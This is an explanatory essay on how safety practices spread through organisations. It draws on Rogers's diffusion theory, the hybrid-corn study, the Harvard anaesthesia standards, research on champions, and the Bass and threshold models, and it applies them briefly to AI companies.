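# How safety practices spread through organisations, and what makes people adopt them

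## What it means for a safety practice to spread

A safety practice is a repeatable way of working meant to prevent harm. For example, a surgical team might read a checklist aloud before the first incision, or a chemical company might let outsiders inspect its plant. Such practices usually begin as a small trial. Some spread until almost everyone in the trade uses them, while others are only ever used by a few enthusiasts. Researchers have studied why since the 1940s, first among farmers and later in medicine, schools and industry. The same question now applies to companies developing artificial intelligence, which are still working out how to test their models for dangerous abilities and who should check the results.

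Adoption is one organisation's decision to use a practice, so a hospital can adopt a checklist and never read it out. Diffusion is the spread of a practice through a group over time. Most of the vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) treats diffusion as a kind of communication, in which word of an innovation travels through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation only has to be new to the people concerned, so a routine that airlines have followed for decades is still an innovation in a hospital that has never seen it.

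### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

The standard model of how practices spread grew out of a study of hybrid corn, which reached Iowa farmers in 1928. According to Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), the hybrid yielded about 20 percent more per acre than the varieties it replaced and stood up better to drought. But the seed lost its vigour after one generation, so farmers who had always saved seed from their best plants now had to buy it every year. DTN Progressive Farmer's *Pioneer Turns 100* (2026) gives the early price as $10 or $12 a bushel, when ordinary seed cost 50 cents or nothing and the Great Depression had begun.

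Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, rural sociologists at Iowa State University, studied how the seed had spread in two farming communities, which the university's *Changing How We Understand Change* identifies as Scranton and Grand Junction. They asked 259 farmers when and how each had taken up the hybrid, and published their study in 1943. All but two of the farmers had adopted it between 1928 and 1941. Rogers reports that only 10 percent had done so by 1933, but 40 percent had by 1936, and nearly all the rest followed within another five years. In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, Ryan and Gross remarked that some Iowa farmers were using the seed ten years or more before others.

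A graph of the total number of adopters over time looks like a stretched S, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. A graph of new adopters per year, drawn from the same data, is bell-shaped. The usual explanation is that people learn to trust a new practice from others who already use it. If five farms in a hundred use a new seed, the other farmers have few users to ask. When fifty use it, almost everyone without it has a neighbour who can vouch for it, and when ninety-five use it, hardly anyone is left to persuade. Mathematical models of spread express this idea in equations. Rogers puts the take-off somewhere between 10 and 25 percent adoption and thinks the spread probably can't be stopped after that. The history of hybrid corn supports his view, but it is less clear whether the same holds for a practice that people can quietly drop.

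Every farmer in the study first planted hybrid seed on only part of his land, usually about an acre, and took, on average, three or four more years to switch completely. On average, farmers adopted the seed about nine years after first hearing of it. Pioneer, the company that sold much of the early seed, accommodated this caution. According to DTN Progressive Farmer, it gave away 8-pound bags and had farmers try the hybrid on half a field.

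The acreage planted with hybrid corn lagged behind the number of farmers growing it. Hybrids covered less than 1 percent of Iowa's corn land in 1932, 6 percent in 1935 and about 99 percent in 1942. The acreage figures cover the whole state and the farmer count covers only the two communities, but trial plots probably account for part of the lag, since a farmer with a single acre of hybrid corn can be counted as an adopter. Counts of organisations that have adopted a safety practice have the same problem, because an organisation that uses the practice in one department counts the same as one that uses it everywhere.

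The farmers Ryan and Gross studied typically first heard of the seed from a salesman, but they most often named neighbours as the people who persuaded them. The peer explanation rests on that finding, which is weakened by its reliance on memories as much as thirteen years old. Ryan and Gross also didn't ask which neighbours had given advice, an omission Rogers regrets, so the influence from farm to farm is inferred. The economist Zvi Griliches later argued that profit was the main driver of adoption.

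### Adopter groups

Rogers sorted adopters into five groups by how early they adopted. He measured earliness in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values vary around their average.

| Group | Share of adopters | Date of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | First 2.5% | More than two standard deviations before the average |
| Early adopters | Next 13.5% | Between two and one standard deviations before |
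| Early majority | Next 34% | Up to one standard deviation before |
| Late majority | Next 34% | Up to one standard deviation after |
| Laggards | Last 16% | More than one standard deviation after |

These percentages come from cutting a bell curve at set points, and any bell-shaped data cut at the same points would give the same shares. They are not evidence of five distinct kinds of people, though many business presentations treat them as if they were. Rogers himself says that innovativeness is a continuum without pronounced breaks, and he compares his groups to the division of society into upper, middle and lower classes.

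Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, objected that Rogers gives no reason why the groups should be the same size for every product, and they doubted that every product follows a bell curve. They did find some basis for two of the cut-offs. A bell curve switches between steepening and flattening at one standard deviation either side of the average, so the outer edges of the two majorities mark real changes in pace, but the line around the 2.5 percent of innovators has no such basis.

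Nobody can assign adopters to groups until a practice has stopped spreading, because the average adoption date isn't known before then. If a practice stops at 30 percent adoption, Rogers's scheme has no group for the other 70 percent, a gap he admits.

The word "laggard" also implies a judgement. Critics of *Diffusion of Innovations* say it assumes everyone ought to adopt and blames those who refuse. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003) repeats this criticism, along with several others. It also cites George Downs and Lawrence Mohr's 1976 argument that there are no fixed types and that anyone can be an innovator if the innovation suits them. This view is more useful for safety practices, because an organisation that refuses one may be stubborn or may have noticed that the practice does not work there.

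### What speeds adoption, and the steps on the way

Rogers names five attributes of an innovation that speed its adoption. Relative advantage is how much better it seems than what it replaces, whether in money, convenience or prestige. Compatibility is how well it fits what people already value, know and need. Simplicity is how easy it is to understand and use (Rogers lists the opposite, complexity, which slows adoption). Trialability is whether people can try it on a small scale first, as the Iowa farmers did. Observability is how easily other people can see the results. Rogers's example is solar water heaters in California, where some blocks had three or four and many others had none.

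All of these are matters of perception, and perceptions can differ greatly from the facts. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, a health worker spent two years urging some 200 families to boil their drinking water. She concentrated on 21 of them, visited each between 15 and 25 times, and persuaded eleven. Villagers believed boiled water was for the sick, so healthy people had a reason to avoid it. Explaining germs did not help. One woman asked how anything could live in water that would drown a person. Rogers blames the failure on the campaign, which ignored both this belief and the women whom other villagers looked up to.

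Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein's 1981 review of 75 studies, which Rogers cites, found that relative advantage, compatibility and simplicity had the strongest support of the five attributes, with less for trialability and observability. Most of the studies of relative advantage also dealt with American commercial farmers, who can decide for themselves and measure the result in crop yields.

In Rogers's scheme, an individual adopter goes through five steps. The first is knowledge, when the person learns that the practice exists and roughly how it works. In the second, persuasion, they form an opinion of it, and in the third, decision, they choose to adopt or reject it. The fourth is implementation, when they put the practice to use. In the last, confirmation, they look for reassurance and may still reverse their decision. The sequence can change. For instance, an employee may adopt a practice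 because a boss requires it, and come to approve of it only later or not at all. People also stop partway through. In countries such as India and Pakistan, surveys found that 80 percent or more of parents knew about family planning methods and approved of them, but only 15 or 20 percent used them.

### When the adopter is an organisation

The farmer who chose hybrid seed also planted it, but in an organisation one person or a small group decides and other people have to do the work. Rogers distinguishes between optional decisions, which each individual makes alone, collective decisions, which a group makes by consensus, and authority decisions, which a few powerful people make for everyone. Authority decisions generally produce the fastest adoption, but people often get around them afterwards. Decisions about American seat belts took several of these forms. Rogers recounts that a 1966 federal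 law put belts in every new car but left it to the occupants to fasten them. For the 1974 models, the government also required a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. The public hated it, and Congress reversed the rule.

A practice has to spread twice, first between organisations and then within each one. Troy High School in Michigan adopted a computerised timetable in 1965 that left students free for about half the day, but the practice failed to spread within the school. The principal had consulted the staff, 13 of whom were opposed out of 35, and the school board had approved. Over a thousand visitors came to see the system in its first year. But students discovered that they could skip class, parents complained, and the opposing teachers took their case to the board. The principal resigned in 1967, and the school dropped the system after its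 fifth year. A survey taken in the autumn of 1965 would have recorded Troy as a pioneer, and Rogers points out that diffusion research had usually stopped at the decision to adopt.

It can be hard to tell even whether an organisation has adopted a practice. Richard Bingham and John Frendreis asked eight officials in each of 276 American cities about three budgeting methods. The chief administrator and the finance officer should both have known whether their city had adopted a method, but they agreed in 86 percent of cases for one method, 70 percent for another and only 60 percent for the third.

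Dispersed power, loose rules and highly trained staff make it easier for proposals to come up in an organisation, but harder to get everyone to carry one out. Rogers gives this as the reason several hundred studies of "innovative organisations" had found only weak patterns. By 1971 Gross, who co-wrote the corn study, had concluded with colleagues that the classical model was of little use for explaining how organisations put innovations into effect. Rogers conceded that they may have been right.

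### Why safety practices are a hard case

Hybrid corn had close to ideal conditions for spreading, because the farmer paid for the seed in spring, saw the crop in autumn and kept the proceeds. A safety practice also takes money or effort up front, but often produces no visible result. Rogers calls this kind of practice a preventive innovation, meaning something a person adopts to avoid an unwanted event that might never have happened anyway. His examples include insurance, vaccination and seat belts. He finds that preventive innovations spread slowly because the reward comes at some unknown future time and others cannot see it. Unlike hybrid corn, soil conservation spread very slowly among American farmers, because they prized high production and it seemed to get in the way.

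The benefit of a safety practice is hard to see. Suppose that a serious accident strikes one plant in a hundred each year, and that a new practice halves the risk. In any one year, 99 percent of plants without the practice would have no serious accident, compared with 99.5 percent of plants with it. A manager couldn't tell whether the practice works by looking at a neighbouring plant, and a single plant would have to keep it up for two hundred years, on average, to prevent one accident. Plants have no equivalent of the half-field trial that convinced Iowa farmers. A fright does sometimes persuade people to adopt a practice. Rogers calls this a cue to action and gives the example of women who start using contraception after a pregnancy scare. In industry, an accident at a similar plant may have the same effect.

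The benefit also often goes to somebody else. When a chemical plant installs a better valve, much of the benefit goes to the families downwind, who did not pay for it. Rogers's components of relative advantage, such as profit, low initial cost, less discomfort and time saved, all concern the adopter. A practice can be well worth its cost to society and still seem like a bad deal to the organisation that has to pay for it.

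The best-known example of slow spread is the use of citrus juice against scurvy, which killed more sailors on early long voyages than battle or accidents did. In Rogers's account, James Lancaster, an English captain bound for India with four ships in 1601, gave the men on one ship three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy, while on the other three ships 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point. In 1747 James Lind, a naval physician on HMS *Salisbury*, tried six remedies on scurvy patients, including sea water, vinegar and cider, and the men who got oranges and lemons recovered within days. The Royal Navy adopted citrus for its crews in 1795, which was 194 years after Lancaster's trial. The Board of Trade adopted a similar policy for merchant sailors in 1865, another 70 years later.

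Rogers takes the story second-hand from an account that Frederick Mosteller published in 1981, so it serves better as an illustration than as settled naval history. Rogers's own details also don't fully support the popular moral that officials sat on a proven cure for two centuries. Lancaster compared one ship with three others, which may have differed from it in more than lemon juice. Reports from Captain Cook's Pacific voyages gave citrus no support, and Lind was not prominent in naval medicine. An official in 1780 would have faced several proposed cures, each with its defenders.

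The Navy readily accepted new ships and new guns over the same years, so a general dislike of novelty cannot explain its delay in adopting citrus. Citrus also had an advantage that few safety practices have, because it cured scurvy as well as preventing it. Sick men recovered and helped the doctor with the other patients, whereas a practice that only prevents harm has no such recoveries to show a sceptic.

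An organisation therefore needs a reason to pay to prevent a harm that may never happen. The four main candidates are financial gain, property rights (a secure legal claim to the practice or to what it earns), status among its peers, and group pride, which is the wish of a profession or industry to live up to its own idea of itself. Status and group pride may each matter as much as either of the first two. The strength of each motive may differ from stage to stage. Somebody first has to run a trial and defend it inside the organisation, and the practice then has to spread from that first adopter to its peers. Later, some organisations still refuse when most others have agreed, and after that someone has to check whether those that agreed are doing what they promised.

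## The first trial and the person who champions it

The first organisation to use a safety practice has no earlier adopters to learn from, so someone inside it has to want the practice enough to push it through. Donald Schon, an American philosopher who had worked as an industrial consultant, called this person a champion. In *Champions for Radical New Inventions* (Harvard Business Review, 1963), he asked why inventors found it so hard to sell new devices to the armed forces and large companies. He argued that such organisations routinely resist new ideas, and that an idea fails unless it finds a champion.

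Later definitions stress persistence and risk. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials*, a 2025 review of health-care research, describes champions as insiders who keep pushing for a change even if nobody recognises or pays them for it. The management scholar Modesto Maidique wrote in 1980 that they must also be willing to risk their position or prestige. The principal of Troy High School took that risk with his computerised timetable and had resigned two years later.

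The champion has to find a ward, plant or team that will go first, and a superior who will protect the trial when it takes time away from other work. Early versions have faults, such as a form that is too long or an alarm that sounds when nothing is wrong, and the champion has to fix them before colleagues decide the whole idea is bad. The champion also has to collect results, because otherwise the case for continuing rests on one person's enthusiasm. In a Canadian children's intensive care unit, for instance, a champion wrote a protocol for using urinary catheters and then audited how often staff used them.

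### The evidence on champions

Most research on whether champions make a difference comes from health care. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviews the 35 quantitative studies it found on the question. Seven measured whether a hospital, clinic or other organisation took up a practice, and five of those linked champions to greater uptake. The 17 studies of whether individual staff used a practice had mixed results. In one, at American cystic fibrosis centres, staff with a designated champion were less likely to apply a guideline on helping patients' parents to stop smoking.

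The result for organisations is fragile. Santos and colleagues rated champions effective if at least 60 percent of the studies found a statistically significant benefit, whatever its size. If one of the five favourable studies had found no significant benefit, the share would have dropped to 57 percent and the rating would have been "mixed".

The designs are also weak. Twenty-three of the 35 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured everything at a single point in time, and 25 recorded only whether respondents thought a champion was present. Only one was a cluster-randomised trial, and it randomly assigned whole clinics to computerised feedback for doctors, not to having a champion. The researchers found out which clinics had champions by interviewing managers and nurses. In a better test, researchers placed 23 champions at random in hospital units and compared those units with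 23 matched units that had none. More staff were vaccinated against flu in the units with champions.

Older reviews were more favourable. Santos and colleagues summarise one that reported a positive effect in 23 of 27 studies of health information technology, but 24 of the 27 were qualitative and relied largely on people's accounts of what had happened.

Such accounts are biased, because people remember champions where the practice succeeded. Everyone can name the nurse who pushed for a checklist if it catches on, but few will think of her as a champion if it is dropped after two months. Surveys about champions will therefore find more of them among adopters, even if champions make no difference. People may also be happier to champion a practice that is already working. Schon's claim has the same problem, since one can always say that a failed idea never found a real champion.

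Miech, Rattray and Damush followed stroke programmes at 11 American veterans' hospitals, making three annual visits and conducting more than 300 interviews. *Necessary but not sufficient* concludes that programmes need champions, but that champions alone are not enough. The rest of the evidence fits well with champions not being enough, but 11 hospitals are a small sample for calling them necessary.

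### Designing the trial

A champion who can choose the site may prefer a famous one. Its name attracts attention and reassures people who cannot judge the practice themselves, but sceptics can attribute its results to better staff and more money. Results from a typical site are more likely to apply elsewhere, though fewer people hear of them. In AI, Anthropic, a prominent company, went first when it published its first scaling policy, a set of rules linking safety measures to what its models can do. A trial can sometimes have both advantages. Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, which introduced new rules for monitoring anaesthetised patients in 1985, included both community and academic hospitals.

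A single champion costs little, and everyone knows whom to ask. Several champions can cover different shifts and professions, and the practice does not depend on one person staying in the job. Gina O'Connor and two colleagues interviewed more than 600 innovators at companies such as Corning and DuPont. According to Babson Thought & Action, a business-school publication, they concluded that firms cannot rely on lone champions. But they were studying commercial products, and the health-care research offers little help in choosing a number. Bunce, Gruß and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons learned about the effective operationalization of champions as an implementation strategy*, note that researchers have reported little on how best to set up the role. The studies that Santos and colleagues reviewed used from one to six appointed champions, and none checked whether staff had enough contact with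 them to be influenced. Having two seems a sensible precaution, if only because people leave.

The champion must also decide how much of the practice to try. Iowa farmers could try hybrid corn on a single acre, but half a safety practice may not give half the benefit. A cheap partial version is easier to get approved, but if it leaves out the part that makes the practice effective, the trial will fail and discredit the full practice too. The American Society of Anesthesiologists faced this choice in 1986 with the pulse oximeter, a device that clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. Eichhorn (2020) recounts in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* that the society only "encouraged" oximeters at first and made them compulsory in 1989. Eichhorn, who was secretary of the committee responsible, had earlier explained that its members worried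 about the price, the supply and how consistently the devices worked. Starting small succeeded here partly because the committee expected to revise its rules.

Deciding what to measure is harder, because serious accidents are so rare. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* reports that the Harvard hospitals had 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in just over a million cases, or about one in 91,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of this rate at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial of a new practice would need more than four million patients in each group. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, from the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, gives the rarity of accidents as a reason why hospital staff and managers paid so little attention to prevention.

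One solution is to measure a more common event that precedes the accident. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a systematic review in which oximeters cut episodes of low blood oxygen by 33 to 67 percent but had no significant effect on deaths. This is decent evidence that oximeters reduce low blood oxygen, and some reason to think they save lives.

A practice that looks for problems will also detect more of them. Islam and Auerbach describe a trial of 20,802 surgical patients in which staff detected more episodes of low oxygen in the patients who wore oximeters, presumably because the device revealed episodes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Anyone counting near misses therefore has to count them the same way with and without the practice, or a good practice can look harmful.

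### The Harvard anaesthesia standards

From the mid-1970s, anaesthesia accidents in the United States led to very large lawsuits, and in 1982 a television documentary brought the problem to a wide audience. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3 percent of the faculty doctors at Harvard's hospitals but accounted for more than 12 percent of malpractice payouts. Harvard insured itself, and its insurer began asking whether such accidents could be prevented. The anaesthesia department set up a committee under John Eichhorn, who was the nearest thing to a champion in this case.

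The committee reviewed past claims and accidents. Holzer (1989), writing for the insurer in *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, says that 13 years of losses were available to draw on. Many of the worst accidents were simple. A breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe, or the oxygen stopped, and nobody noticed in time. Eichhorn describes an old routine in which an anaesthetist looked around about every five minutes and wrote down the vital signs. Some then went back to a crossword, and some left the room.

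The department adopted its standards on 25 March 1985 and revised them that July, according to APSF's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, list what they required:

- An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout.
- Staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes and display the heart's electrical activity continuously.
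- They had to monitor breathing and circulation continuously, by at least one of several listed methods for each.
- Every anaesthesia machine needed an oxygen analyser, and ventilated patients needed an alarm in case the breathing system came apart.
- A means of taking the patient's temperature had to be within reach.

The rules allowed for unusual circumstances and excluded pain relief during labour. They were otherwise compulsory, and the committee deliberately called them standards rather than guidelines. An anaesthetist who injured a patient while wilfully ignoring a published standard could expect to lose a resulting lawsuit.

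*Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) records that the committee expected resistance but met very little. The committee had talked to the people who would have to follow the rules, and most of them already did much of what it asked, so its job was easier than that of most champions.

The national society adopted standards in October 1986, about 19 months after Harvard. Ellison Pierce, a Harvard anaesthetist who had been the society's president in 1984, had proposed a national standards committee, and Eichhorn brought that committee the unpublished Harvard text. The society's delegates passed the resolution easily, only two months after the Harvard paper appeared. Eichhorn did not publish his analysis of the accident figures for another three years, so evidence that the standards reduced accidents cannot have persuaded the delegates. Islam and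 Auerbach conclude that doctors accepted monitoring largely at face value.

The accident figures were encouraging but limited. Eight of the 11 accidents between 1976 and 1988 were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or deliver enough oxygen, and only one of the 11 happened after mid-1985. An unchanged rate would have produced two or three in that time, but Islam and Auerbach point out that the difference was not statistically significant. Eichhorn cites a later review of more patients that found a more than fivefold reduction.

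Insurers responded quickly. Harvard's insurer had charged anaesthetists five times the premium of its lowest-risk doctors. Pierce reports in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* that by 1989 the multiple was three and premiums had fallen by 33 percent in a year. Elsewhere, insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who agreed to follow the national standards. In *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, Turpin (1990) mentions a discount of 25 percent in Kansas and one in Texas that began at 6 percent and later rose to 25.

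Eichhorn treats the lower premiums as a form of proof, arguing that actuaries don't cut premiums out of charity. But part of Harvard's 1989 cut went to every specialty. Many of the discounts elsewhere were a reward for agreeing to the standards, so they are little evidence of whether the standards worked.

Insurance claims are better evidence. Pierce reports that a state-controlled insurer in Massachusetts had 27 major claims for oxygen deprivation in the 18 months to the end of 1986 and none in 1988. Turpin puts the insurer's earlier average at only six to eight a year, so the two must have counted differently, but both describe a steep fall. None of the six such claims in the second half of 1987 involved an anaesthetist who had joined the insurer's monitoring scheme, though those who joined may have been more careful to begin with.

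Other changes must explain some of the gain. Islam and Auerbach cite estimates that anaesthesia killed about 5,000 Americans a year in the 1970s and about half that number in the 1980s. The lower estimate dates from 1985, before the national standards existed. Anaesthetists also had better training and safer drugs, and oximeters were spreading before anyone required them. The trial of 20,802 patients found that oximeters made no difference to deaths or complications, but it was far too small to show whether they prevent rare accidents. At Harvard's rate, the expected number of accidents in a trial of that size is about 0.25.

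Anaesthetists who examined 1,175 closed malpractice claims were much more optimistic. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), they judged that using an oximeter and a carbon dioxide monitor together might have prevented 93 percent of the preventable injuries. They already knew that each case had gone wrong, which makes it easy to see what would have helped.

The standards probably prevented some accidents, because the alarms they required detect the failures that had been injuring patients. But the fivefold reduction almost certainly includes the effects of training, drugs and new devices. Nearly all the favourable figures also come from people with a stake in the result. Eichhorn wrote the standards, analysed the accidents and edited the newsletter in which Pierce, Holzer and Turpin published. Holzer acknowledged that he gave his opinion "without benefit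 of scientific analysis". A champion is often the only person willing to collect results, but someone else should check them.

### Champions inside AI companies

Staff who push for safer AI products usually have less to work with than Eichhorn had. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people doing "responsible AI" work, which covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The most studied tasks are testing for bias, making models' outputs explainable, and writing documentation. Testing for catastrophic risks is a different job, but the people doing it may face similar obstacles.

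In the earlier studies, the work typically depended on individual advocates. Developers came across bias by chance, or began an informal assessment after a casual chat with colleagues. Studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs and regular in-house procedures, and at some companies good documentation now counts towards staff performance targets. Most of these studies interviewed different people at different companies, so differences between the samples may explain some of the apparent progress. However, one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too thought the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

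The main obstacle is still that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than building and releasing products, a problem mentioned in more than 120 of the 161 papers. Responsible-AI teams are understaffed, and their jobs are often insecure. They must work to the product team's timetable, which may leave time for only a superficial check, and managers push back when a safeguard costs money or delays a launch. Some staff burn out, and others avoid the work altogether. Many of those who stay worry that they are just ticking boxes. Start-ups find it harder still, because they are struggling to survive and seldom have a dedicated team.

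Deng and colleagues' review identifies four ways practitioners think they can win support. One is to make the work easier, for example with tools that fit into engineers' existing workflows. The others are to appeal to long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, or the need to comply with present or future regulation. Explainability work, for instance, gained support when managers saw that customers wanted it. Practitioners also warned that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, and only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of which arguments staff believe in than of which ones work.

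The main difference from Harvard is information. Eichhorn's committee had 13 years of claims, an insurer asking questions, and a figure any dean could understand. A team that stops the release of a biased or dangerous product has no claim to cite as evidence. Regulation can partly fill that gap, since managers already know how to weigh the cost of a fine or a lost market.

### Signs that a trial is failing

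A practice can fade after its champion leaves. Santos and colleagues include a study of a newborn intensive care unit in India where two champions promoted skin-to-skin contact between mothers and babies until July 2011. By August 2012 the unit had no champions. Over the next two years, the odds that a mother gave skin-to-skin care were about half what they had been, and the average duration also fell. Breastfeeding in the same unit showed no clear change. The study covers only one unit, and other things may also have changed there, but few studies track what happens after champions leave.

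Practices don't always depend on a champion to last. A survey of 104 American community pharmacies found no significant link between how effective the champion was and whether a vaccination service lasted. This may be because an established service has its own budget, trained staff and regular customers.

Other signs appear while the champion is still there. Staff may fill in the form after the work instead of during it, or use the practice only when the champion is on shift. Managers may keep extending the pilot without deciding what result would make them adopt or drop it. Deng and colleagues report that at AI companies it is often unclear who is responsible for keeping documentation up to date, so the job tends to fall to whoever cares most. One simple test is to check the records after the champion takes a month's holiday.

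## From the first adopter to its peers

When a practice works at one organisation, others may adopt it because they are copying the first adopter or because of an outside influence, such as a new law or a persistent salesman. A graph of adopters can look the same in both cases. People promoting the practice should focus on persuading the next organisation if organisations are copying each other, and on strengthening the outside influence if that is driving adoption.

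### The Bass model

The best-known equation for imitation comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, whose *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) tested it against past sales of eleven household goods. Bass assumed that the time at which someone first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it. In his equation,

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

N is the number of adopters so far and M is the number who will ever adopt, so M − N is the number still to come and N/M is the share who have adopted. The rate of new adoptions is dN/dt. The coefficient p represents influences from outside the group, such as advertising, which work even if no peer has adopted. The coefficient q represents imitation, which has more effect as the share of adopters grows. For products, estimates average about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q when time is measured in years.

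Suppose that twelve companies will all adopt a practice eventually and that one already has. Let p be 0.05 and q be 0.6, values chosen only for illustration. In the first year, each of the other eleven has a chance of 0.05 + 0.6 × 1/12, or 10 percent, so the expected number of new adopters is 1.1. Repeating the sum one year at a time gives these rounded figures:

| Year | Adopters at start | Chance for each remaining company | Expected new adopters |
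|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 16% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 23% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 33% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 53% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 59% | 0.7 |

By the end of the seventh year, 11.5 companies have adopted. If q were zero, meaning that no company imitated another, the same outside influence would bring the total to only 4.3.

The equation predicted the timing and height of the sales peaks well in Bass's data. But it cannot predict that a practice will stall, because the user has to supply M, the number of eventual adopters. If only three of the twelve companies would ever adopt, the curve would have much the same shape but level off at three.

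### Why a dozen companies don't follow a curve

The figures in the table, such as 2.1 adopters, are averages over many imaginary histories, so a real industry can differ from them. If each of eleven companies has a 10 percent chance of adopting in a given year, the probability that none adopts in the first year is 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31 percent. About one time in ten, two years would pass without a new adopter. Such luck would average out among a thousand companies, but in a group of twelve, a champion who persuades no one for two years can't tell whether the practice is bad or they were just unlucky. In a group that small, Rogers's take-off zone of 10 to 25 percent also covers only the second and third adopters.

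Bass treated all potential adopters as alike, which is another poor fit for a small industry. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter started from their differences. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover innovations as well.

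Imagine ten companies with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The company with threshold 0 adopts unprompted, which is enough for the company with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the next, and eventually all ten adopt. Now suppose that the company with threshold 1 becomes slightly more cautious and wants to see two adopters first. The first company adopts and nobody follows. A change further along the line stops the cascade later:

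| Thresholds of the ten companies | Average threshold | Companies that adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last row adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). All ten companies are keen on the practice and would adopt it if just one other company did, but none goes first. An observer would probably conclude that the industry had no interest in the practice. Granovetter warns against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does.

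If r(t) is the share of the group that has adopted by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). Adoption stops when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met has already adopted. Macy and Evtushenko state the condition for full adoption in numbers of members rather than shares. For every whole number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L members must have a threshold of L or less.

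Real people don't follow thresholds exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which members sometimes joined early, held back or dropped out by chance. They drew groups of 100 at random from one population with an average threshold of 25 percent. When members followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the rest failed, though the groups' average thresholds were nearly identical. When members made errors about 3 percent of the time, all the groups of 100 reached full participation within 25 rounds, because members who joined by chance raised participation enough to meet other members' thresholds. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable. After 100 rounds the standard deviation of their results was 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when nobody made errors.

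Macy and Evtushenko advise leaders of large groups to build general enthusiasm and be patient, and leaders of small groups to make sure the instigators turn up. Their evidence comes only from simulations, but the reasoning applies well to an industry of a dozen firms, where one missing company can leave a gap that may take years to fill by chance.

### Why one example is often not enough

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) lists several ways adopters influence their peers. Adopters pass on information about the practice and how it turned out. Peers may feel uncomfortable differing from people whose approval they value, or worry that a rival has gained an advantage. Some innovations, such as fax machines, also become more useful as more people have them. A shared database of near misses would be a safety practice of this kind.

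One contact is enough to pass on news or a cold, but a practice that is costly or may not work usually takes more, a pattern sociologists call complex contagion. The first adopter may be unusually rich, have an unusual problem, or be wrong. When a second organisation independently makes the same choice, all of these explanations become less likely. A third organisation would also look less foolish if it adopted the practice and the practice failed.

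Friends of friends often know each other, so news that travels among them keeps reaching people who have already heard it. News therefore spreads fastest through ties between distant social circles. But if people need to hear from several adopters before they adopt a practice, the repetition helps.

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested this with 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Centola gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and randomly placed them in one of two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often buddies with each other. In the random networks, people had the same number of buddies, but two buddies rarely had another buddy in common. Centola tracked how registration spread for an online health forum that nobody outside the experiment could find. He started each network with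 one randomly chosen person, and whenever someone registered, their buddies got an email inviting them to join. He ran six pairs of networks for three weeks each.

On average, the forum reached 53.77 percent of people in the clustered networks and 38.26 percent in the random ones, and spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after only one. A third email added a smaller gain, and later ones had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people received that many. Under 15 percent of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with over 30 percent of those who had received two and 40 percent of those who had received three.

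The comparison between networks is strong evidence, because Centola assigned people to them at random and advertising couldn't interfere. The figures on return visits are weaker evidence, because the number of emails wasn't assigned at random. They still suggest that organisations which join after a single nudge may be the least committed.

Registering for a website is also far easier than changing how a hospital or a factory works. Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for behaviour that takes time, costs money or causes discomfort. That is plausible, but his experiment didn't test it.

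### Practices nobody can see

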